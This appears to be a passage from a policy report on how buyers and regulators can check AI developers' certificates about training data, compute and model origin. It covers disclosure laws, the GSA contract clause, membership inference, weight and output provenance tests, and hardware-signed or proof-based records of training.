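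However, the law requires only a "high-level summary" and provides for no audit or specific penalty. Warrington Parker, of the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, an analysis for a state legislative committee predicted enforcement under California's general unfair competition law. Someone would then have to suspect that a summary was false and bring a case.

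Elon Musk's xAI has challenged California's AI training-transparency law in court. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law while the case continues (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The case has since reached a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute filed a brief in July in favour of greater transparency (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

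### A private certificate for licensed data

Fairly Trained, a non-profit that Ed Newton-Rex founded after leaving Stability AI, has certified generative AI models since 2024. Its certificate is a private label with no legal force. All the training data must be owned by the developer, covered by a contract with someone entitled to license it for training, available under a suitable open licence, or in the public domain. A developer that relies on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, doesn't qualify, even if a court would find its copying lawful.

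Fairly Trained also requires the developer to show that it checks whether its suppliers hold the rights they sell, and that it keeps records of the data in each training run. The review relies mainly on the developer's written submission. One unlicensed collection would disqualify a model, so the certificate implies that the developer has disclosed all its training data, but a reviewer who relies on the submission sees only the sources the developer chose to describe.

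The developer pays Fairly Trained an annual fee, and certification appears to need renewing each year, which is sensible because developers keep adding data. Fairly Trained appears to reserve the right to withdraw a certificate if it learns that a model does not meet the standard. But without routine inspection of training files, withdrawal depends on someone else discovering the books in the training data.

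The image-generation company Bria AI was one of the first that Fairly Trained certified. Blankvoort and colleagues gave Bria's EU summary full marks for transparency in every section on data sources, and noted that a developer using only licensed data has relatively little to disclose. Bria may well be truthful, but a developer that falsely claimed to use only licensed data could produce an equally good summary.

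### Inspecting the files and the licences

To find out what data a developer really used, an inspector has to look at how the developer prepared it. The developer collects files, removes duplicates and unwanted material, converts the text into tokens, and stores them in thousands of files called shards. During training, a program reads the shards and logs how many tokens it has processed.

An inspector can pick a dataset from D's list and follow it through each stage to the shards. This confirms that D used the dataset, but it can't reveal the books, because they aren't on the list. To test whether D used only the listed datasets, the inspector has to work backwards, picking passages at random from the shards and searching for each one in those datasets. If a passage isn't in any of them, D has to explain where it came from.

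The books make up 0.13 percent of the tokens, so a random sample of about 2,250 passages has a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the collection. At 500 tokens a passage, the inspector would read about 1.1 million tokens, less than a ten-millionth of the total.

The inspector should search for the text itself rather than trust the labels in D's records, because D could have labelled the books as part of a web crawl. The search will still miss some books, because a passage from the missing collection will match a listed web crawl if that crawl contains a pirated copy of the book. Passages that D's own models generated will match nothing, so D needs to keep records of those too.

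For licences, the inspector has to establish whether the person who signed held the rights, whether the licence covers training, which countries and dates it covers, and whether the files D used are the files it licensed. These checks are still needed when the data is freely available. The European Commission warns in its template that a public dataset may contain material that other people own. A developer could also name a dataset correctly without knowing what is in it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford investigation that found many images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public image dataset.

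### Comparing fingerprints

Sampling only works if D shows the inspector the shards it actually trained on. D could prepare a clean set for the inspection and leave the books out. A fingerprint, or hash, makes this substitution harder. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short number. Changing a single character of the file changes the number completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same number.

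The developer would calculate the hash of every shard of training data before training and register the hashes with the verifier. Later, the verifier would choose some shards, ask the developer for them and calculate their hashes again. If the hashes match, those are the files the developer registered. Registering the hashes reveals practically nothing about the contents of shards the verifier doesn't open.

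But a hash doesn't show what D did with the file. D could register a shard and never train on it, or train on a shard it never registered. A mismatch may not mean cheating either, because even an innocent change, such as removing a duplicate page, produces a new hash. For the same reason, a register of hashes of known pirated collections would catch only a developer that used a collection without altering it.

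Vandendriessche and colleagues try to solve the first problem by having an independent platform run the training. The developer uploads the data and settings but can't run its own code. The platform downloads the inputs, trains the model, hashes the data and the finished model, and signs a record that links them. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature and compare the hashes. In the tests they report, the system reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files.

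The platform is a laboratory prototype that handles only certain classification and prediction tasks on tables and images, so no developer could train M on it. It also accepts an existing model as a starting point. D could train a model on the books elsewhere, upload it, and continue training on the listed datasets. The platform would record the hash of the uploaded model correctly but would have no record of the books. Its record can support the claim that only the listed datasets were used in the training it ran, but B would still have to find out about any earlier training.

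### Testing the finished model

Membership inference tests whether a model saw a particular text in training. Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it processes, so a tester measures how well the model predicts a passage. If the prediction is unusually good, for instance much better than that of a similar model known not to have seen the passage, the tester infers that the passage was in the training data. D would only have to let B query M and see the probability M gives each next token.

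Membership inference tests, which try to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, work poorly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters that were trained on a public dataset called the Pile, so the researchers knew which texts were in the training data. In most settings the tests barely beat random guessing. Large models are trained on each text only a few times among an enormous number of others, and texts outside the training data often resemble texts in it. Some earlier tests succeeded by detecting that the training texts were older than the comparison texts.

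Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) then tried a test that needed much more computing power, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many comparison models of up to 1 billion parameters, with each text in the training data of some models but not others. The test did better than chance, but in realistic settings its score stayed below 0.7. The score is the probability that the test ranks a text from the training data above one that was not in it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

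B could try to make up for a weak test by using many books. Suppose the test flags 10 percent of books that were in the training data and 5 percent of those that weren't. If B tests 1,000 of the missing books, it should get about 100 flags if D trained on them and about 50 if not. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. But this only works if B knows that the false alarm rate is 5 percent for these books on this model. If well-known novels are easier to predict, the rate might be 10 percent, and B would then expect about 100 flags even if D hadn't trained on the books.

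Zhang, Das and colleagues make this objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). To measure the false alarm rate, a tester would need a model identical to M except that its developer left out the disputed books, and nobody has one. They recommend planting random text in the data before training. For example, a publisher could choose one of 1,000 random phrases, each equally likely, and insert it in its books. If M was not trained on the books, the chance that this phrase would be the most familiar to M of the 1,000 is 1 in 1,000. But the publisher must insert the phrase before D collects the books.

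*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tests a whole dataset at once, which is closer to what B needs. The method combines several measures and compares the suspect texts with similar texts that the model can't have seen. On parts of the Pile, it distinguished the training texts from the others with no false positives. The threshold was a 10 percent probability of a chance result, which is lenient for an accusation of fraud. B would also need comparable books that D definitely didn't use. Only D knows which those are, unless B uses books published after the training run.

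If M recites long passages of an obscure book, the evidence is much stronger. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. But the largest models they tested had not memorised most books, so B learns almost nothing about whether D trained on a book if M fails to recite it. A negative result from any of these tests could mean that M saw the text once and retained no detectable trace, or that D trained M not to repeat it. Even a positive result shows only that the text was in the training data somewhere, perhaps on a web page in a dataset D did list.

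### Finding the missing books

Of these checks, sampling backwards from the shards is the most likely to find the books, but it also requires the most disclosure. The inspector needs to search every listed dataset, including those D licensed in confidence, and will learn roughly how much of each dataset D used. Developers guard that mixture closely, and the EU's template does not require them to publish it. D could limit the exposure by having an independent inspector work on its premises and report to B only the passages that match none of the listed datasets.

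Testing M would reveal far less about D's business, but B would first have to guess which books to try. B could start with collections that other developers have used. A suspicious result would be a good reason to demand an inspection, though it would not prove that the certificate was false.

If D prepared shards without the books for the inspector, B could compare their token count with the training log. The shards would hold about 14.98 trillion tokens, and the log would show 15 trillion. D could hide the difference by repeating other data, unless it had registered the hashes of the real shards before training or kept records from which B could replay part of the run. Someone who worked on the data might also report the books, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office now has a tool for whistleblowers. B should not count on finding the collection on D's computers, because 200,000 books take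 up about 80 gigabytes as plain text, which fits on a laptop and can be deleted in moments. If D bought the collection, the seller will still have the invoice.

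## Checking claims about a model's origin

D's certificate also states that D trained M from scratch in country A. Suppose this is false. F, a company in country C, used 8.7×10^24 FLOP to train an open-weight language model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. D fine-tuned F's model with another 3×10^23 FLOP and sold the result as M. The certified total of 9×10^24 FLOP is correct if it covers both companies' work, but D did only a thirtieth of that work.

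Many developers build on other companies' models, and most do so openly. According to The National Law Review, roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, are based on the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba. Models that governments promote as national are often built on foreign ones too. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think builds on Qwen, and so does the current version of Singapore's SEA-LION. South Korea reportedly dropped the company Naver from its national model programme for relying on pre-trained components that were not independent.

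### Four countries for one model

"Origin" can mean the developer's nationality, the place of training, the base model, or who controls the system. Suppose F rented its chips in country E and a holding company in country G owns D. Each meaning then gives a different country.

| Meaning of origin | Answer for M | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's nationality | A, where D is incorporated | Company register |
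| Place of training | E for F's run, A for D's fine-tuning | Cloud invoices, data centre records |
| Base model | C, where F is based | Comparison of M with published models |
| Control | G, through D's owner | Ownership records, contracts |

Control can also mean the power to switch a model off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The National Law Review. The order worked because customers reach those models through Anthropic's service. Neither F nor its government could switch off M this way, because D has its own copy of the weights. But F decided how to train the base model, so M may have behaviors from that training that D never noticed.

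A state can claim authority over a model because of the chips used to train it. A US export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of advanced closed models trained anywhere in the world in facilities built around American AI chips. The government stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 but never removed it from the regulations. The rule would probably not cover F's model, because F published the weights.

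### The GSA clause, from ban to preference

In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, wrote three versions of a contract clause on AI (552.239-7001), changing the rules on origin each time.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), allowed only "American AI Systems", which it defined as systems developed and produced in the United States. It prohibited any AI component "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". If D were an American company, M would have failed this test because of F's weights.

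The same would be true of many products that buyers think of as American. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a typical system with a model from a US company, training data labelled in Kenya, open-source parts from research laboratories around the world, chips made in Taiwan, and servers in Virginia. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) notes that the draft gave no test for "produced" and asks whether GSA would use "substantial transformation", an existing test in trade law.

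GSA dropped the ban in June. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the new draft directed contractors to maximise their use of models from companies that are incorporated in the US and that no foreign government can compel to disclose government data. It allowed incidental foreign components if they brought no security risk or foreign control. F's model could hardly count as incidental, since it makes up nearly all of M. The June draft also ruled out core models developed by entities under the control of an adversary government, so M's eligibility would have depended on which country C was.

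GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it has been in force since 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the clause, a class deviation, as essentially policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. According to Mondaq (2026), the clause applies if a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of the model.

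| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign models and components | Banned | Incidental components allowed; preference for models under US jurisdiction | Preference for systems developed, managed and operated in the US |
| Disclosure of foreign influence | Whether the contractor's systems were configured to meet foreign rules | 30 days' notice of changes made to comply with foreign law | Changes made at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements |

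The disclosure duty was also controversial. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* noted that the March draft would require contractors to disclose that they had configured a system to comply with European Union rules. BSA, a software industry association, asked GSA to drop the duty or limit it to special changes made at a foreign government's request. The final wording still covers changes made to meet foreign requirements, so a developer that adapts its model to the EU AI Act probably has to disclose this. Agencies will therefore receive disclosures about ordinary legal compliance alongside any about censorship or surveillance, and will have to work out which ones matter.

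### What a contractor states, and on what evidence

Suppose a contractor, P, sells a federal agency an assistant that runs on model M. According to MeriTalk, P must maximise its use of US systems that are protected against foreign government control. After due diligence, it must also disclose whether anyone modified M for a foreign government. P must use its best efforts to vet the subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the system.

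The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says P can demonstrate that diligence with attestations from its subcontractors and with existing audit or certification papers. It also acknowledges that a contractor using somebody else's model may depend on the provider for information about foreign modifications. P could therefore ask every question the clause requires, receive a false certificate from D, and pass the falsehood to the agency in good faith. P must report a material violation within 72 hours, but only once it has actual knowledge of one.

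Nobody in this chain has to ask F, because contractors must pass the clause's terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and F only published a file. Contractors also don't have to pass the terms on origin and foreign control down to developers of fully open models, who publish the architecture, weights, code and data. FedScoop reports that this exception doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the weights. The distinction makes sense for verification, because outsiders can study how a developer made a fully open model, whereas F's weights file contains no record of its training data.

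The agency can confirm some of P's statement without D's help. Company registers show where D is incorporated, and federal security audits of cloud services show where the servers are. To test the claim that D trained M "from scratch", the agency could ask for the compute records. M's declared run would occupy D's 10,000 chips for 30 days, but the fine-tuning took about one day. If the cloud provider's invoices cover a single day, D did not train M from scratch on those chips.

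The agency may also test the model itself. According to FedScoop, the government has the right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which could arguably include descent from a foreign model. Getting the weights might be harder, since under the June draft contractors need not disclose them. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) suggests that the March terms could make a contractor that lies liable under the False Claims Act.

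Congress took a blunter approach in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which bars the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models from US intelligence systems. Agencies can easily apply the ban to products that carry DeepSeek's name. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a contractor could fine-tune them and sell the result under an American brand. Before lawyers could decide whether the ban covers that product, someone would have to discover that it was built from DeepSeek's model.

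### Comparing the weights

The strongest evidence that one model descends from another is in the weights. Two developers who train the same kind of model from scratch start from different random numbers, and their finished weights remain unrelated even if they use identical data. Fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly.

An inspector can therefore line up the two files and calculate the cosine similarity of matching blocks of weights. This means multiplying the paired weights, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the two blocks' norms (a block's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights). The similarity is 1 for blocks that are identical or differ only in scale, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Two blocks of 4,096 by 4,096 independent random numbers centred on zero would rarely have a similarity more than 0.001 from zero. After one day of fine-tuning,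 most of M's blocks would probably score close to 1 against F's.

The inspector has to choose the right blocks of weights to compare. In January 2026 the head of another Korean company accused Upstage, a participant in South Korea's national programme, of deriving its Solar Open model from a Chinese one. The accusation relied on the similarity of the models' normalisation weights, small sets of numbers that keep signals within a steady range. The numbers in each set are mostly positive and similar in size, so the sets point in nearly the same direction even in unrelated models. Upstage showed its training logs and intermediate versions of the model saved during training, and the accuser apologised.

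D could also disguise M's weights by renumbering its neurons and moving the connected weights with them. M would give the same answers, but the weights in the two files would no longer be in matching positions. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) develops tests for both situations.

Their first test assumes that nobody has disguised a model's origin. It shuffles one model's neurons many times and measures the model's similarity to the other after each shuffle. If the models began from independent random numbers, the original order should match no better than a shuffled one, and would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating 999 shuffles. The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

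The test for disguised models compares the internal signals that models produce when they process the same text. It also worked reliably in the researchers' experiments, even when they had retrained individual layers from scratch, but it doesn't give exact probabilities.

Both tests compare M with a specific candidate base model. To confirm that D trained M from scratch, B would have to compare M with every plausible base. If B tried 10,000 published models with a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, it should expect about ten false matches, so it would need a much stricter cut-off. B also can't compare M with a secret model unless that model's owner cooperates. A match doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third, so B needs dated training records as well.

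### Comparing the outputs

If B can only send questions to M, it can compare M's answers with those of the suspected base. Related models tend to choose the same next word more often than unrelated models do. But all competent models agree on easy words, so B has to measure how often unrelated models agree.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) compare the suspect pair's agreement with the agreement between unrelated models, and use a statistical test to decide whether the pair is unusually close. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were derived. The models had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to M, which has 100 billion.

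Even a good test produces many false accusations if false certificates are rare. Suppose 1,000 developers certify that they trained their models from scratch, and 20 of them are lying. A test that catches 85 percent of derived models and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag 17 liars and about 10 honest developers. More than a third of the accusations would be wrong. The verifier should treat a match in the outputs as a reason to ask for the weights, not as proof.

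### Embedded fingerprints

F could make M easier to recognise by planting a fingerprint in the base model before publishing it. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to give a particular answer to a secret key. The models still gave this answer after fine-tuning, so an owner could send the key to a suspect model and check for the answer. An unrelated model is very unlikely to give the exact answer by chance.

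Some fingerprints of a model's origin are accidental. In 2024 a small team that included Stanford students released Llama 3-V, a model that interprets images. The Chinese developers of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 noticed that Llama 3-V could read characters from ancient bamboo slips. They had trained their own model to do this on privately labelled data, and Llama 3-V made the same mistakes as theirs. Two of Llama 3-V's authors apologised, and the team withdrew the model.

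B can check for a planted fingerprint only if F planted one and is willing to share the key. D may also try to remove or block it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, defeated all ten published fingerprinting schemes they attacked while keeping the models useful. A wrong reply to the key therefore shows very little, although a correct reply is strong evidence of descent.

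### Distillation

Suppose instead that D started M from random weights and trained it on millions of answers from F's model, a process called distillation. A weight comparison would correctly show that the two models began independently, because they share no weights. D's claim to have trained M from scratch would be true in one sense, although M might have learned much of its behaviour from F's model.

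Similar answers from two models are weak evidence that one was distilled from the other, because the web contains a lot of text that AI models wrote. In late 2024, users noticed that a DeepSeek model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek might have trained it on ChatGPT's answers deliberately, or it might have collected web pages that contained them.

The owner of the original model may have better evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. An owner's usage logs can show that somebody collected its model's answers, but not which model the collector trained on them. F has no such logs, because D can run the downloaded model on its own machines.

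Watermarks can link the answers to the new model. A watermark slightly changes how often a model chooses certain words, following a secret pattern. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the pattern. With access to the new model's weights, they could detect training on watermarked instructions even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked, with a probability below 1 in 100,000 of getting such a result by chance. But D controls its copy of F's model and could generate the answers without a watermark.

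Even with perfect evidence, B would need a rule for how much distillation changes a model's origin. If B worries that a foreign government could obtain its data, distillation hardly matters, because F never receives that data. If B worries about political bias or hidden instructions, the source of the training answers could matter more than D's nationality. An authority that cares about distillation should therefore require developers to list every model whose outputs they trained on.

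### Should a model have one country of origin?

Supporters of a single country of origin can point out that governments already label most imported goods this way, and that officials can apply a label without understanding the technology. A buyer may also learn about legal risk from the label. The National Law Review argues that a "sovereign" model built on an American or Chinese base inherits that base's legal exposure. For that reason alone, the buyer of M would want to know about F.

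It is hard to choose which fact should determine the label. The law professor David Collins, writing about digital goods in general, suggests that countries could agree to use the residence of the key service providers, the location of software development, or the location of the hardware that stores the data. For M, the first criterion points to A and the second mostly to C. The third points to wherever the buyer puts the servers, so moving M to a data centre in another country would change its origin without changing its weights. Collins also mentions counting development hours or contributions to the algorithm. But if an authority measured contributions to M by compute, F would account for 97 percent, even if D had done all the work that made M worth buying.

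Collins adds that traditional rules of origin suit digital trade badly, because anyone can copy data almost for free and send it to many places at once. Some exporters of ordinary goods already give up a lower tariff to avoid the paperwork. A developer could likewise forgo a mild preference for domestic models, but under a ban it would not have that option, so a ban creates a stronger incentive to lie about origin.

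A certificate for an AI model would be more useful if it had four separate entries instead of naming a single country. D would list its place of incorporation and its owners, the places of training, any base model, and the company that runs the servers. B could check each entry separately, against different evidence. An authority worried about data access could look at the servers and owners, while one worried about hidden behaviour could look at the base model. D could still lie about F, but it would have to do so in a specific entry that B could test by comparing weights.

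## Certificates signed by hardware or backed by mathematical proof

So far B has tested D's certificate against evidence from elsewhere, such as electricity meters, cloud invoices and M's weights. D could spare B much of that work by attaching evidence B can check directly. The computers that trained M could sign a record of what they ran. D could keep enough material for B to repeat part of the training. Or D could supply a mathematical proof that the computation ran as described.

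The methods below are prototypes, laboratory results and proposals, although some use security features that chip makers already sell for other purposes. No regulator appears to require any of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty hardware-based methods and found that those most needed to verify an international treaty were the least mature.

### Records that a computer signs

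An AI bill of materials lists everything that went into a model: the data, code, settings and any earlier model it was built from. Aguirre and Millet (2024) explain in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that a verifier can't check this list by retraining the model, because the same code and data can produce different weights each time and retraining would cost too much. The record therefore has to be made during training.

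AICert, a tool that the start-up Mithril Security built with the non-profit Future of Life Institute, makes this record with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that most servers contain. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describes the process:

1. As the server starts, the TPM stores a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware to the operating system. Programs can add to these stored values but can't overwrite them without restarting the server.
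2. AICert downloads the starting model and the training data, hashes them, and stores the hashes in the TPM.
3. The server trains the model.
4. AICert hashes the finished weights and stores that hash too.
5. The TPM signs all the stored values with a key that it derives from a secret inside the chip.

B checks the signature with the TPM's public key, then compares the software hashes with the published values for AICert. It also hashes the data files D hands over and the weights D is selling. If D trained on a different file or sold a different model, one of the hashes won't match the certificate.

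This is strong evidence that a certificate is authentic. It is also good evidence that the certificate is accurate about which files went into a run and which weights came out. The compute figure is less reliable, because the training software calculates it and the TPM only signs the result. The record doesn't establish that the certificate is complete beyond the run it covers. If D generated training examples on another server, AICert would hash the examples but would not count the operations that produced them.

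The prototype that Aguirre and Millet describe covered only fine-tuning, ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and had not had an outside audit. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* claims that the tool doesn't slow training, but warns users not to rely on it in production.

Vandendriessche and colleagues built a training platform that hashes a developer's data and model and produces a similar signed bill of materials without secure hardware. B has to trust the platform's operator instead of a chip. In the team's tests, producing a bill took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, whether the training job lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. They ran these small jobs on one consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about the overhead for a model like M. They suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. The prototype signs every bill with a single key,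 so anyone who stole the key could sign false bills.

### Workload certificates for a large cluster

M's main run used 10,000 chips for 30 days, so a record of one server is not enough to describe it. Chip makers already sell part of what D would need. In confidential computing, a processor encrypts the data it is working on so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and signs a report on the software it has loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protection now covers the main processor and the AI chips attached to it.

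To check such a machine, B would verify two signatures. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the main processor uses an Intel-certified key to sign a report of what the machine loaded at startup. The AI chip provides evidence that it is a genuine Nvidia chip running in confidential mode. B would then know which software the machine started with, but not what the machine did for the next 30 days.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not been formally peer reviewed, proposes a workload certificate to fill that gap. The design depends on secure boot, which stops a chip from running system software unless an approved party has signed it. If D can't turn secure boot off, the approved software is present for every job.

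When D loads a job, it declares whether the job trains a model or runs one, and where in memory the weights and the data are. The approved software checks the declaration against what the chips do. During training, for example, chips regularly combine their results to update the weights, and the software can look for this pattern. It then signs either a certificate for the job or a log that B can test later. The check is necessary because D could disguise a model's weights as a harmless-looking output file. Baker and colleagues list reliable detection of such disguises as an unsolved problem. D could also connect uncertified chips to the cluster, so the certified ones would have to check each other's software before exchanging data.

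A workload certificate could also help check D's claim that it used only the listed datasets. *PAL\*M* (2026) uses a hash that covers a collection of items regardless of their order. Software can update this hash with each batch the model reads, then compare the result with the hash of the registered data. If the two match, the run read the registered passages and no others. The 200,000 missing books would then have to be among the registered files, where an inspector could find them by sampling.

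Confidential computing seems to cause only a modest slowdown, although the available figures come from running models, not training them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Training involves far more traffic between chips, so the slowdown for D could be larger.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor" that can inspect all the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. These processors would combine their records across a cluster and sign a claim, such as that a model's training took less than a stated number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase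 the signing key.

This way, D could give B the statement it needs without revealing anything else about M's design. The same devices could also enforce rules, for instance by refusing to run a training job above a limit. This would give whoever sets the rules considerable power, which a government that only wants to check compute figures does not need. Petrie and colleagues make enforcement optional and acknowledge that several technical problems remain.

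### Replaying part of the training

D can also provide evidence without special chips by keeping checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at intervals during training. B picks a few intervals at random. For each one, B loads the checkpoint from the start of the interval, trains with the same data and code, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Researchers proposed this method, called proof-of-learning, in 2021.

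Suppose D saved M's weights 1,000 times. At two bytes per weight, the checkpoints fill about 200 terabytes. Each interval between checkpoints took 43 minutes on D's cluster, and B could replay 30 of them, picked at random, on 1,000 similar chips in nine days. If D had invented a tenth of the intervals, B would have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one invented interval. If D had invented only one, the chance would be 3 percent.

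A replay of an honest training run doesn't match the original exactly. Chips round each result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on which part of a chip finishes first. Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments these differences were small compared with signs of cheating, so B could allow a margin of error. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the trainer instead shares a log of its rounding, which lets an auditor repeat the training and compare hashes of the weights at each stage to find where the two runs first diverged. But repeating all of M's main run would take the auditor another 9×10^24 FLOP, so a full repeat makes sense only for a serious dispute over a smaller model.

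A successful replay also doesn't prove that D trained the model that way. Researchers later found ways to construct a false training history that passes the replay test. For example, a developer might join pieces of different runs, or choose data and starting weights that lead to the result it wants. Baker and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the declared training produces the claimed weights and whether anyone could have written a convincing declaration without doing that training.

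Proof-of-training-data, a 2023 method, adds tests for the second question. The developer has to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from random numbers it couldn't choose. The checker also tests whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the text the model has just trained on, as normally happens, and looks for sudden jumps in the weights. These tests block the known attacks that depend on carefully ordering the data. But according to Baker and colleagues, the tests have been studied only to a limited extent, and a developer might still find a new attack or hide one in its training code.

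The rule on starting weights would help B check the claim about origin. If M had to begin from random numbers that B could reproduce, D could not have started from F's model and passed. But D would have to agree to this before training, so B can't use the method to settle a dispute about a model that already exists. The random order of data also doesn't work when a model writes its own training examples as it learns, which D might have it do in post-training.

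Replay gives B good evidence of accuracy for the sampled run, but B still needs D's signature to establish authenticity. Replay gives no evidence of completeness, because D can keep a perfect set of checkpoints for one run and none for another. It is also intrusive, since B needs the data, code and weights. Baker and colleagues suggest running the replay on a small cluster that both sides guard, with D controlling how much information leaves.

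Replay can also happen during training, on older chips without security features. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a secure main processor keeps the model and the random numbers, while ordinary AI chips do the heavy calculation. The processor then checks a random sample of their results by recomputing them. The system is for training that protects the privacy of people in the data, but the same division of work could support other claims about training.

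### Proving the computation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets D convince B that a computation was done correctly without showing B the secret inputs. D first publishes a hash of the inputs, so it can't change them later. It then rewrites the computation as a long list of equations, called constraints, that are all true only if every step is right. D produces a short proof from these constraints. Random choices that D couldn't predict when it published the hash determine what the proof has to cover. If D made up the result, the proof would almost certainly fail.

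With a proof of training, D would keep M's design, data and weights secret, and B would learn only that some set of weights and data matching the published hashes produced M. A valid proof establishes accuracy more firmly than a chip's signature does, because B doesn't have to trust the chip. As with the other methods, B needs D's signature to know who is making the claim, and the proof covers only the run D chose to prove.

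The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang review earlier systems and propose a new one in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026).

| System | What D could prove with it | Largest model | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One answer from a model | 81 million parameters | About an hour |
| zkLLM | One pass of a model over its input | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
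| VeriLoRA | One step of a light form of fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proposal | A whole pre-training run, by sampling | 405 billion, on paper | 2 to 10 percent of training cost (estimate) |

M's pre-training run would have had an enormous number of steps, each much larger than the one in VeriLoRA's test. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the compute needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, D's cluster would need about 41,000 years to prove its 30-day run. The earlier systems also prove a slightly different computation, because they convert a model's decimal numbers into a form that suits the equations.

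Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would avoid most of the computation by proving only a sample of the training. Before training starts, D publishes a combined hash of the training plan, the data and the starting weights. During training, D's chips hash selected intermediate results at every step and add the hashes to a public chain. A device under the auditor's control separately hashes the traffic between D's servers, so that D can't invent the records of a run that never happened. The auditor then picks a step, and D repeats it and proves that randomly chosen results follow from the plan, the data and the weights.

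D could also commit in advance to a maximum number of FLOP. Each proof would carry a running total and fail if the total exceeded the limit. This would be close to ideal for B, since D could prove that the declared run stayed under 10^25 FLOP while keeping M's design secret.

The proposers estimate that the extra work would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, but nobody has built the system yet. Most of the added cost comes from forcing the chips to round the same way every time, which slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. For larger models, developers commonly split individual calculations across chips, and existing settings that make the results repeatable cut communication speed between chips by 64 to 89 percent. The proposal relies on new software to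 avoid that slowdown.

By the paper's figures, proving even one complete step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 1,024 chips about seven hours. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a mix of checks to use a fraction of a percent of the training budget. They also calculate that the auditor would almost certainly notice if 1 percent of the entries in a result were wrong, but only if it checked that result. If D falsified 1 percent of the steps and the auditor checked 30, D would still have a 74 percent chance of escaping detection.

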